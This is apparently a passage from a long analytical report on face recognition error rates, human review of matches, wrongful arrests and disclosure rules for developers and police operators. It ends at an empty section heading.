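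In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) chose the middle rule, leaving inconclusives out of the denominator because prosecutors normally use definite conclusions as evidence against a defendant. It also wanted courts to hear the upper limit of the error rate as well as the best estimate. For the FBI fingerprint study, the estimate was 1 in 604 and the upper limit 1 in 306. For cartridge cases, they were 1 in 66 and 1 in 46. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as scientifically valid, with an error rate that jurors would probably find surprisingly high. It did not yet accept firearms comparison, because only one study had a suitable design. The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations.

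PCAST objected that many older firearms studies excluded another kind of case, in which the right gun was not among the options. Examiners could therefore match samples by elimination. Those studies found about one false identification in 5,000 conclusive answers, compared with one in 66 when the right gun could be absent. A face search test has the same flaw if it searches only for people who are in the gallery.

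PCAST's denominator is not quite right for weighing a particular identification. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not reported an identification, so inconclusive answers belong in the denominators of both rates in the likelihood ratio. In the cartridge case study, examiners reported an identification in 98.6% of same-gun comparisons and 1.0% of different-gun comparisons, which gives a ratio of about 98. That ratio holds only if examiners are as cautious at work as in the study. If at work they would have turned a tenth of the 735 inconclusive answers into identifications, the false identification rate would be 4.4% and the ratio about 22. This possibility is a better reason to worry about inconclusives than the 35% in the table, which counts an inconclusive answer as if it were a false identification.

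Errors also cluster among examiners, as they do among faces. Five of the 218 firearms examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. The average rate is therefore too high for most examiners and too low for these five, so a defendant would want to know the record of the examiner in the case.

### Images the software cannot process

Face recognition software can also be inconclusive, because it sometimes finds no face in a picture or can't turn the face into a template. The National Physical Laboratory treated these failures as searches that returned no candidate. In a mated search that counts as a miss, which is reasonable, since the police have failed to find the person. In a non-mated search it counts as a correct result, so rejecting difficult images lowers the software's false positive identification rate (FPIR).

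This made almost no difference in the British test, where only one of the 3,513 mated searches failed, on a selfie. It could matter a lot with stills from shop cameras. Suppose a force tries 500 mated and 500 non-mated searches, and the software can't process 200 images of each kind. It gets 285 of the remaining 300 mated searches right and returns a stranger in 15 of the remaining 300 non-mated searches.

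| | Leaving out the failures | Counting the failures as "no candidate" |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR | 285 / 300 = 95% | 285 / 500 = 57% |
| FPIR | 15 / 300 = 5% | 15 / 500 = 3% |

A seller could combine the 95% with the 3% and describe a product nobody has tested. Detectives can best judge how many suspects they will find from the 57%, and how far to trust a completed search from the 5%. Readers can work out both figures if the tester also publishes the number of failures, as the laboratory did for each type of photograph.

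Operators can reduce failures by marking eye positions by hand, as the laboratory did. A force that doesn't do this should expect slightly worse results than the test's.

The software also could not make usable templates from some custody photographs, so the laboratory's gallery was slightly smaller than planned. If a person's only photograph fails, every search for that person will miss, even though they are in the police database. In a live deployment, a face that the camera never detects is not counted among the faces scanned.

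The laboratory also left the identical twins' comparisons out of the FPIR, although the software had processed their pictures without trouble. With about ten photographs each, the twins accounted for some 20 non-mated searches. If most of those had returned the other twin, the FPIR at 0.90 would have been about 0.5% instead of 0.0%. A tester can defend the exclusion, because one chance pair of twins among 401 people would otherwise largely determine the result. But the 0.0% then applies only to people without an identical twin in the gallery.

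### Alerts whose truth nobody establishes

Outside the laboratory, somebody has to decide whether each alert was correct. An officer can usually do this by stopping the person and checking their identity documents. If the person disappears into the crowd, or the officer compares the two pictures and does not stop them, the record contains only a judgement about whether the faces looked alike.

The ten false alerts in London include four people whom nobody stopped. Big Brother Watch objects that the police have also recorded some alerts as true although officers never stopped or checked the person, which is a bigger problem for the error rate. If the 30 or so unconfirmed alerts in the force's log for the first half of 2026 were all wrong, the number of false alerts would quadruple, and the rate per face would rise from about one in 300,000 to one in 75,000. Most of the 30 were probably right,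 given how rarely the alerts that officers check turn out to be wrong, but with so few known errors, the rate can depend heavily on how a small number of unconfirmed alerts are counted.

Outsiders have little evidence for checking these classifications. Garbett asked whether people stopped after an alert could have a written record, and the Mayor of London replied that the police have no duty to make one for any stop. By Garbett's count, officers stopped 925 people after an alert in 2025 without taking further action, and arrested 1,130. Many of the 925 were presumably on the watchlist and obeying a court order, so they don't count as false alerts. But anyone among the 925 who was misidentified, and whose alert the force logged as correct, would have no document to help them dispute it.

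Errors are even harder to confirm in retrospective searches, because an investigator who drops a lead seldom proves that the candidate was the wrong person. A force that reports no known errors may therefore have no means of finding them. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a record, because it assumes that somebody would have noticed an error.

### Wanted people who pass unnoticed

The system doesn't record the people it misses, so deployment records give the numerator of the TPIR, the number of correct alerts, but not the denominator, the number of people on the watchlist who walked past. The log of the London railway trial that Liang describes would look the same whether nobody on the watchlist had used those stations or a hundred of them had and the system had missed them all.

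Police can find some of the people the system missed. Essex Police replayed footage at a lower threshold and found four more possible matches, although a replay still misses anyone who scored below the new threshold. Officers on the street could also record each wanted person they recognise without the system's help. If they spotted 20 people who were on the watchlist and had passed the camera, and the system had alerted to 15 of them, the estimated TPIR would be roughly 75%. That estimate would be too high if the faces officers recognise most easily are also the easiest for the software to match.

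The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, accepts only one method of measuring how often a system recognises people on a watchlist. It tells forces to add people they know, such as officers or staff, to a separate "Blue Watchlist" and count how often the system alerts when they walk past. The college also warns forces and vendors not to focus too much on raising this rate, because doing so could produce an unmanageable number of false alerts.

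Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that the Metropolitan Police use an officer on such a list to check that the system is working. This is a sensible way to catch a dead camera, but it doesn't measure accuracy. If the system recognised one officer all five times they passed the camera, its true recognition rate for that officer could still be as low as 55%, and the result would be almost no evidence of how well it recognises anyone else.

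To measure the TPIR, a force needs many different volunteers. If 200 people each walk past once, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. For a group of 50 within that sample, the margin is about eight points, too wide to detect most differences between groups that British tests have found. Sending 20 officers past the camera ten times each would also produce 200 passes, but would repeat the problem of the 401 volunteers and their ten photographs. The force should also enrol the volunteers using old or mediocre pictures like those on its real watchlist, because fresh portraits would make them easier to find than the people on that list.

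## Human review and the error rate of the whole process

A false match harms nobody if a human reviewer rejects it. British police cite this check when critics raise the software's errors. The Home Office has said that police are confident their training and working practices protect the public from the bias in the Police National Database software. Testing that claim requires error rates for both the reviewers and the software.

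### From a false match to a wrong decision

In a non-mated search, police can act on the wrong person only if the software returns a stranger and the reviewer accepts that stranger:

chance of acting on a wrong person = FPIR × chance that the reviewer accepts a false candidate

The table applies this to three of the National Physical Laboratory's FPIRs for the Cognitec software. The 40% acceptance rate is how often people chose a wrong person in an experiment that the psychologist David White describes in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The other two acceptance rates are invented.

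| Threshold | FPIR | Reviewer accepts 40% | Reviewer accepts 10% | Reviewer accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 100% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Without a threshold, only the reviewer keeps strangers out. Even a reviewer who wrongly accepts somebody from only 1 list in 100 lets through more strangers than the software would without a reviewer at a threshold of 0.85.

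Reviewers also reject some correct candidates. The share of enrolled people whom the whole process finds is the TPIR multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognises the right person when that person is on the list. A reviewer who rejected every candidate would never accept a stranger but would also never find anyone, so a force needs to know both how often the process accepts strangers and how often it finds enrolled people.

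The FPIR and the reviewer's acceptance rate are not independent. Most people could tell a suspect from a stranger picked at random, but the software picks the strangers who look most like the suspect. A stricter threshold lets fewer strangers through, and those few are the closest lookalikes. Suppose a force raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and its reviewers then accept 50% of false candidates instead of 20%. The FPIR falls to about a thirteenth, but the chance of acting on a wrong person falls only to about a fifth, from 0.54% to 0.1%. A larger gallery supplies closer lookalikes, which also makes the reviewer's task harder.

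### Passport staff and lists of eight faces

The 40% comes from *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which tested people on the kind of list that passport staff check for fraud. An older version of the Cognitec software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport application, on average six to ten years old. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

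| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day at work and did no better than untrained people. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the staff, because half of the lists didn't contain the applicant. Like the software's accuracy, a reviewer's accuracy is therefore an average over lists with and without the applicant, weighted by how common each kind is, and it hides the difference between them. The specialists correctly rejected about 25 percentage points more of the lists without the applicant than the other groups did, and found the applicant about 18 points more often. They were just as likely as everyone else to answer "not there" when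 the applicant was on the list.

Years of service made no difference to the scores of either group of passport officers, and individual scores ranged from about 20% to 85%. Knowing that a "trained operator" checks each match is therefore little help in judging how good the check is, unless the force has tested that operator. The same seems to hold in other jobs. Burton, Dimmock and Salton (2026) list studies in which police officers, bank tellers, notaries and bouncers matched faces about as well as students. Forensic examiners sometimes do better.

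Part of the difficulty came from the software. In an earlier experiment, people made errors on about 30% of line-ups of ten faces, compared with more than half of the passport lists. The passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes the right person harder to spot, but ageing can't explain why people did about as badly on lists that contained only strangers. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are easier to mistake for the applicant.

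One unexpected result fits that explanation. People usually find faces of another ethnic group harder to match, but participants in this study judged 52% of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants correctly, compared with 48% for Caucasian applicants. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more potential lookalikes to choose from when it searched for a Caucasian face. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

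The researchers suggest halving software's benchmark scores to estimate how a system performs with its operators. This rule is too crude, because the 48% mixes lists where the staff found somebody with lists where they correctly found nobody, and only the first kind is relevant to a TPIR. Police operators may have more than 18 seconds, and they can ask a colleague. But they often have to work from a blurred still, whereas every photo in this experiment had passed passport quality checks.

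### Longer lists, better software and ranked results

A police force can make the reviewer's task harder or easier by changing the candidate list. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the list's length in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*. One of their experiments used Australian government face examiners and lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With 100 candidates, both novices and experienced reviewers accepted more strangers as matches, found fewer of the right people, took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who didn't find a match early were prone to guess.

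A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but the reviewer is less likely to pick that person out. With good photographs, the extra length gains almost nothing. With blurred probes, it may bring in more of the right people, and the force has to weigh that gain against the extra strangers its reviewers would accept as matches.

Better software can also make reviewers less accurate. Reviewing earlier research, Argueta and colleagues describe how Clothier and others compared candidate lists from older and newer face matchers. The newer software's lists contained more strangers who could be mistaken for the person being sought, so examiners were less likely to select the right person when that person was listed and less likely to reject the list when the person was absent. Newer software still helps, because it puts the right person on the list more often and, with a threshold,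 sends reviewers fewer false lists. But the whole process improves by less than the software's own test scores suggest.

The order of search results influences the people who review them. In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues ran fingerprint searches and shuffled the results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Some examiners have since proposed hiding the scores and shuffling every list. A mark showing where the match threshold falls would help an investigator judge a lead, but an operator should see it only after recording a decision.

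People can also fail to benefit from software that is better than they are. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, gave participants pairs of faces together with the decision of a simulated recognition system. The participants did worse than the system would have alone, because they missed many of its errors and overruled some of its correct decisions. This experiment suggests that human review lets many of the software's mistakes through and adds others, although the police describe it as a filter that removes those mistakes.

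### Witnesses and photo line-ups

In the United States, police often show the chosen candidate to a witness in a line-up of six photographs. The other five show "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. The suspect is in the line-up because the software found the face similar to the culprit's, so the line-up is not an independent check on the software.

Argueta and colleagues tested how this affects witnesses, using 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student learned a man's face by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't, took a one-minute break, and then viewed a line-up of six photographs one at a time. Some line-ups contained the man. In the others, the innocent "suspect" was the most similar stranger that software had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The fillers stayed the same.

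| Suspect in the line-up | Line-ups shown | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Stranger from 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Stranger from 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Stranger from 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be chosen than any one filler. This was nearly true of the strangers from the two smaller galleries, whom students chose in 8% to 9% of line-ups, compared with 6% to 7% for the average filler. Students chose the strangers from the largest gallery 2.4 times as often as the average filler.

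A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a witness's choice of the suspect supports his guilt. Students chose the right man in 54.9% of the line-ups that contained him. They were 6.7 times as likely to choose the suspect if he was the right man as if he was a stranger from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as likely if the stranger came from the largest. If an investigator thought before the line-up that the suspect had a 10% chance of being the culprit, a ratio of 2.7 would raise that to 23%, which is far too low to justify an arrest.

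These numbers are rough. The witnesses were students who had just studied several photographs of a man, while a real witness might be a shopkeeper who glimpsed a robber months ago. All the faces belonged to Black men, and only eight served as culprits. Only six strangers represented the largest gallery, each in about 17 line-ups, so one very close lookalike could account for most of the 21 wrong choices. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because closer lookalikes should fool more witnesses. Police galleries can also be a thousand times larger than the largest one in this experiment.

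The researchers also report that students who chose somebody from a line-up with a stranger from the largest gallery were more confident than those in the 5,000-image condition (6.2 out of 10 versus 5.4). They interpret this as evidence that lookalikes make witnesses surer of their mistakes. But two-thirds of those in the largest-gallery group chose fillers, so the group's average mostly reflects confidence in those choices rather than in choosing the lookalike.

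### How police came to arrest Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Investigators sent a still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, who searched it against 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates. An examiner looked through them and chose the ninth, a picture of Robert Williams.

Detroit police then showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but hadn't witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

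People made every decision after the search. The software ranked eight other candidates above Williams, so the examiner didn't simply accept the top result. Both the examiner and a contractor chose his face, but they compared his picture with images from the same video, so the second comparison added little to the first. If the examiner had a 40% chance of accepting a stranger and the contractor a 20% chance, the chance of both doing so would be 8% only if their mistakes were independent. But a face similar enough to fool an examiner is more likely than most to fool the next person too. A phone record or a receipt placing Williams elsewhere would have been a much better check than having another person compare the images.

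Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked an innocent person from a line-up after a face search. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the police used an old driving licence photograph although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the United States in recent years. Like the Federation of American Scientists' earlier count of nine, this is a minimum, because a case becomes known only if somebody discovers the error and makes it public. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to an arrest.

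The Florida man in the CBS report told police that he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. They used the face match to discount his alibi, although police should check a match against evidence such as an alibi. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a complaint filed in September by a woman who spent six months in jail. She alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating it.

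Indiana now forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless other evidence supports the suspicion. Such a rule would probably have prevented several of these arrests. It makes suspects put in line-ups more likely to be guilty, so a witness who picks the suspect is more likely to be right, even though the line-up itself is no more accurate.

### British investigators who took leads for evidence

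The British police inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. According to the Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, some investigators treated search results as evidence or did too little to corroborate them, and in a small number of cases this led to inappropriate action.

Inspectors also found problems outside the operator's check. Some users uploaded blurred probes or images containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Police had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them could still appear as candidates. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. If reviewers accept the same share of false candidates from every group, the same disparity will appear among the people officers wrongly investigate.

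Pete Fussey, the former adviser on police facial recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but the report describes investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police remained committed to using it responsibly.

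The account gives no rates, and "a small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many the inspectors examined. CaraComp reports inspectorate figures showing that about 216,000 searches a year return a possible match. If police wrongly acted on a candidate in 1 in 1,000 of those, they would pursue the wrong person about 216 times a year. The findings disprove the strongest version of the police claim, that careful checks follow every match, but they don't show how often the checks fail.

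### When human checks work better

The Metropolitan Police's record with live facial recognition is the best evidence for human review. Officers stopped six of the ten people who set off false alerts in 2024–25 but arrested none of them.

Officers' judgement of the pictures was probably not the main reason for the fall in mistaken stops. Officers stopped people after 47% of the known false matches in the early London trials and 60% of those in 2024–25. With only ten false alerts in the later period, the difference could easily be due to chance, and officers may have had other reasons for not stopping the other four people. The software now produces far fewer false alerts, but there is no evidence here that officers have become much better at rejecting them.

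After a stop, an officer can ask for a name and identity documents, which don't depend on the person's appearance. That check rejected all six strangers. Comparing the person's face with the picture again would have been less reliable. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared live people with photo cards and accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else.

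An investigator can rarely settle the result of a retrospective search so quickly. They can check the candidate's identity, but establishing whether the candidate is the person in the video requires evidence about where the candidate was, which takes time to collect.

Skilled people can still improve accuracy a great deal. White's 2018 article, in the copy published by the University of New South Wales (UNSW), reports a test in which researchers combined one facial examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm. The combination made no errors and did better than either the algorithm or a single examiner alone. Specialists also did better on masked faces, which many operators fail to identify. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of pictures, and both groups outperformed the controls.

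The perfect score came from combining separate judgements, so one could correct the other's mistakes. A police operator who reviews a candidate list sees only the faces the software has selected, in the order it ranks them. To get closer to the experiment, a force could have an examiner compare the probe with the leading candidate without seeing the score or the ranking, and require both the examiner and the software to support the match. The examiner would still face a lookalike chosen from millions, so the result on a small set of test pairs probably overstates what the force would achieve.

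### Records that would measure the reviewers' errors

A force can measure its reviewers' error rate by planting searches with known answers among their ordinary work, much as White and colleagues suggest. It could use shop cameras to photograph 300 volunteers who have no custody picture, then send the images to reviewers as if they came from real cases. Any candidate a reviewer accepted would be a mistake. If the reviewers accepted nobody, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their rate of wrong acceptances at about 1%, provided no one reviewer handled too many of the searches. Searches for another 300 volunteers, whose pictures are in the gallery, would show how often reviewers find the right person. Each set of 300 searches is about 1% of the number British police run in a month.

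The test must resemble the force's own work. Planting too many mated searches would teach operators to expect a match, and operators who recognised the test images would take more care over them. Mueller (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* that software can help people notice rare mismatches but can also bias them. Operators should therefore see exactly what the system normally shows during the test.

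Test searches can't show what investigators do with a lead, so a police force also needs records of its real cases. The record of each search should contain the probe, the candidate list, the operator's decision and what the investigator did next. A second operator should judge a sample of the lists without knowing the first operator's decision, because frequent disagreement means that at least one of them is often wrong.

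Existing figures fall well short of this. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counts 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches. Of those 81, 57 came from the Police National Database and the rest from a database of child abuse images. The count doesn't show how many candidates operators rejected or how many of the leads turned out to be wrong. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the data protection regulator's audits of a sample of forces, published in August 2026, found mixed compliance.

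Most wrong acceptances don't lead to an arrest, so a police force that counts only wrongful arrests will miss them. When an investigator drops a lead because the candidate was in another city or in prison on the day of the crime, the operator accepted the wrong person, and the force should record an error even though police never contacted the candidate.

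## What evaluators should require developers and operators to disclose

A police force could keep all of these records and still publish only a false alert rate per face. Regulators, buyers and courts therefore need to specify which figures they want and in what form, and to know who should supply each one.

### A disclosure list

In the table, the developer makes the software, the tester is an independent laboratory, and the operator is the police force or business that runs the system.

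| Item | Minimum form | Error it prevents | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and software | The task, live or retrospective, and the product's name and version number | Applying one product's results to another product or task | Developer, operator |
| Threshold | The setting in use, the maximum length of the candidate list, who may change either, and a dated log of changes | Quoting results from a setting nobody uses | Operator |
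| TPIR and FPIR | Both rates at that threshold, from the same test | Combining the best figures from two settings | Tester |
| Gallery | Numbers of images and people, by sex, age and ethnicity, in the test and in use | Expecting a small gallery's FPIR from a large one | Tester, operator |
| Base rate and PPV | A likely range for the base rate, how the operator estimated it, and the PPV at both ends | Reading a low FPIR as a high chance that a match is correct | Operator |
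| Rates by group | TPIR and FPIR by age band and by sex and ethnicity combined, naming the worst group for each error | Hiding one group's errors in an average | Tester |
| Probe quality | Face size in pixels, pose, lighting and age of the photographs, in the test and in a sample of real searches | Expecting portrait results from camera stills | Tester, operator |
| Counts | Numbers of people, searches and errors, 95% intervals, failed images and every exclusion | Mistaking no observed errors for no errors | Tester |
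| Reviewer error | How often reviewers accept a planted stranger and recognise a planted right person | Assuming that the human check catches everything | Operator |
| Yearly record | Searches or faces scanned, alerts, stops, arrests, known errors and unresolved cases | Judging a system by its successes alone | Operator |
| Retest triggers | The changes and error counts after which the figures no longer hold | Quoting results for software or conditions that have changed | Developer, operator |

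Developers and operators have to report TPIR and FPIR at the same threshold. A brochure for the Cognitec software could accurately list a TPIR of 99.0% at one threshold and an FPIR of 0.0% at another, although no single threshold achieves both.

The last column matters as much as the others because a developer can't honestly promise a PPV, and an operator can't work out a TPIR from its deployment records. An evaluator who receives a PPV from a developer or a TPIR from an operator should ask where the figure came from.

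A new version of the software is an obvious trigger for a retest, since the old threshold may mean something different on the new scores. Other triggers need a number that the operator sets in advance. With most programs the FPIR roughly doubles when the gallery doubles, so an operator might promise a new test once its gallery has grown by half. A force that expects about one false alert a year could decide to stop if it gets three in a month, because chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in 11,000. Essex Police had three false alerts within nine days in August 2025.

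### The list filled in for the Police National Database software

The next table applies the list to the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software. Most of the information in the middle column comes from the test's published report, and the laboratory deserves credit for including it.

| Item | Public | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Use and software | FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, for retrospective searches of the Police National Database | Whether the police have changed the version since the test |
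| Threshold | Results at five thresholds and with none | The setting the police use, and who may change it |
| TPIR and FPIR | A pair of rates for each setting | Which pair applies |
| Gallery | 179,916 images in the test, 16.5 to 19 million in use | The make-up of the real database, and the FPIR at its full size |
| Base rate and PPV | 47% in the test | The base rate in police searches, and so the PPV |
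| Rates by group | Worst FPIR: Black women, 9.9% at 0.80. Worst FNIR: Black men, 17% at 0.90 | Rates for people of mixed or other ethnicity, who made up 24 of the volunteers |
| Probe quality | Faces in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes | The quality of the images police submit |
| Counts | 401 people, 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches, one failed image, twins left out | How many volunteers produced the false matches |
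| Reviewer error | Nothing, as the test covered only the software | Both rates |
| Yearly record | 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of them with a possible match | How many matches were correct, and how many people the police wrongly pursued |
| Retest triggers | None in the laboratory's report | What would prompt another test |

Most of the missing information has to come from the operator. The Home Office presumably knows the threshold setting and could easily publish it. Anyone could then look up the matching pair of rates in the laboratory's results, at least for good photographs and a gallery of 180,000.

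At a threshold of 0.80, about 106 searches returned a stranger. The laboratory itself could disclose how many volunteers accounted for those searches, which the report omits. The fewer volunteers there were, the less the FPIR should rise on the full database.

Readers also need to know how many comparisons a tester made before calling a difference between groups statistically significant. The laboratory compared sexes, ethnic groups and age bands for both rates, which makes at least twelve tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If no groups differed and the tests were independent, twelve tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The laboratory acknowledges this problem but judged a correction unnecessary. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.4% here. The FPIR gap between Black women and Black men would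 still be significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time, but the overall gap between women and men would not, because its probability is 2.5%.

### An AI-text detector advertised as 98% accurate

The same questions apply to detectors that don't identify people. Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool that could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a human or an AI had written a text. In its *Complaint* of August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy its customers mostly submitted. Two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had trained the model on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. Their paper, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy on abstracts but at best 74.5% on non-academic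 text, where the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. A buyer who asked about the intended use and the test material would have found the problem. Asking for both error rates would also have helped. If half of the non-academic samples were human, the two figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of human writing. An FTC press release calls the 53% an "accuracy rate" and quotes an official who compares the product to a coin toss, but a coin toss would have flagged half of the human texts, not 4%. The base rate also matters, as it does for faces. If 100 of 1,000 texts were AI-written, the tool would flag about 53 of them and 38 human ones, so about four in ten accusations would be false.

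### What existing rules require

None of the rules below covers the whole list, and most of them deal with either the developer or the operator.

The National Physical Laboratory followed ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-2, the international standards for testing and reporting biometric performance. A buyer can take that as a sign that the tester used accepted methods. But a test that meets these standards can still leave most of the right-hand column above unanswered, because a laboratory can't report on searches it doesn't observe.

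The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both developers and operators. Developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many police uses, must give operators instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the amended text, these must state the level of accuracy "including its metrics" and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy and its metrics but names no metric, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods. A developer might therefore declare a TPIR without an FPIR. A regulator could object that such instructions aren't "complete", which the Act also requires, but it would have to establish this case by case. Article 13 also doesn't require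 anyone to show the instructions to the public.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep the system's logs for at least six months. For retrospective biometric searches, they must also document each use and report every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports nearly match the yearly record in the list, but the article doesn't specify which figures they must contain, lets operators leave out sensitive police data, and allows one report to cover several deployments. A police force could therefore combine a deployment that found nobody with one that found hundreds of people, and the authorities would see only an average that looks acceptable.

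The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the start of these duties for such systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Britain, which is outside the EU, is drafting its own rules. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced on 4 November 2026 an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. The government also promised independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and legal codes of practice for the police and for private businesses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies and monitor compliance.

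One of these proposals would let police use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people may be in the area. This should raise the base rate, and therefore the PPV, by keeping cameras away from places where hardly anyone on the watchlist will pass. But the announcement doesn't specify which figures forces would have to publish, and its own examples suggest why the new codes should. It reports that police at the Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, but it gives neither the number of faces scanned nor the number of false alerts.

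The announcement also calls the new retrospective search software "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", but gives no threshold or sample size. If this is the Idemia software, the evidence is the laboratory's test on 401 volunteers, which found no errors but was too small to prove that no group is at a disadvantage. The ICO, the data protection regulator, asks for more than a single test before purchase. It says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that forces should routinely test for unfair outcomes, including those that arise from who is on the watchlist.

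Indiana's legislature regulated what police do with a face match instead of how they measure accuracy. Its rule against line-ups based on a match alone has been in force since 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). The text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), doesn't specify how strong the other evidence has to be. The rule is still stricter in one respect than the EU's ban on adverse decisions based "solely" on a retrospective match. Under the EU ban, police in a case like Robert Williams's could argue that the contractor's choice from the line-up gave them a second reason for the arrest. Indiana's rule would have forbidden the line-up unless police already had other evidence. Such a rule protects people even if every published error rate is wrong, but it doesn't help buyers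 or anyone else learn how often the system fails.

Medical researchers have a reporting standard that is more like the disclosure list. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. Under the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist, researchers should give at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, which provides a headline figure for readers. They should also report the test's intended use and how it fits into the clinic's workflow. The checklist has a column where researchers write where in their paper they reported each item. Evaluators of identification systems could use a similar column and accept "unknown" as an entry, but not a blank.

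American regulators have mostly had to act after customers had complained or been harmed. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the false accusations at Rite Aid between 2012 and 2020, which included the search of an 11-year-old girl, partly to poor photographs, badly trained staff and the decision to put the cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. A test of the software alone would have missed all three problems. Asking about probe quality, reviewer error and yearly outcomes would have revealed most of them while the cameras were still running.

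The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which settled the Workado case, contains the most detailed list of test records in any of these rules. The company must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing each metric, the mix of human and AI texts, its steps to keep training material out of the test, and its explanation of why the data suit the expected use. It must also keep its confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong answers like the one for the hypothetical watchlist deployment at the start. However, the order binds only one company and doesn't require it to publish these records.

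The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have required the company to post a statement of its supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, although one of its clauses still refers to it by name. Two advocacy groups asked the agency to require independent testing, and one also wanted the company to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The agency declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient protection. That may be true for a $49 subscription that buyers can try on their own writing, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify secrecy about software used to search a custody database, because the people in the database can't try it out.

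### Objections to disclosure

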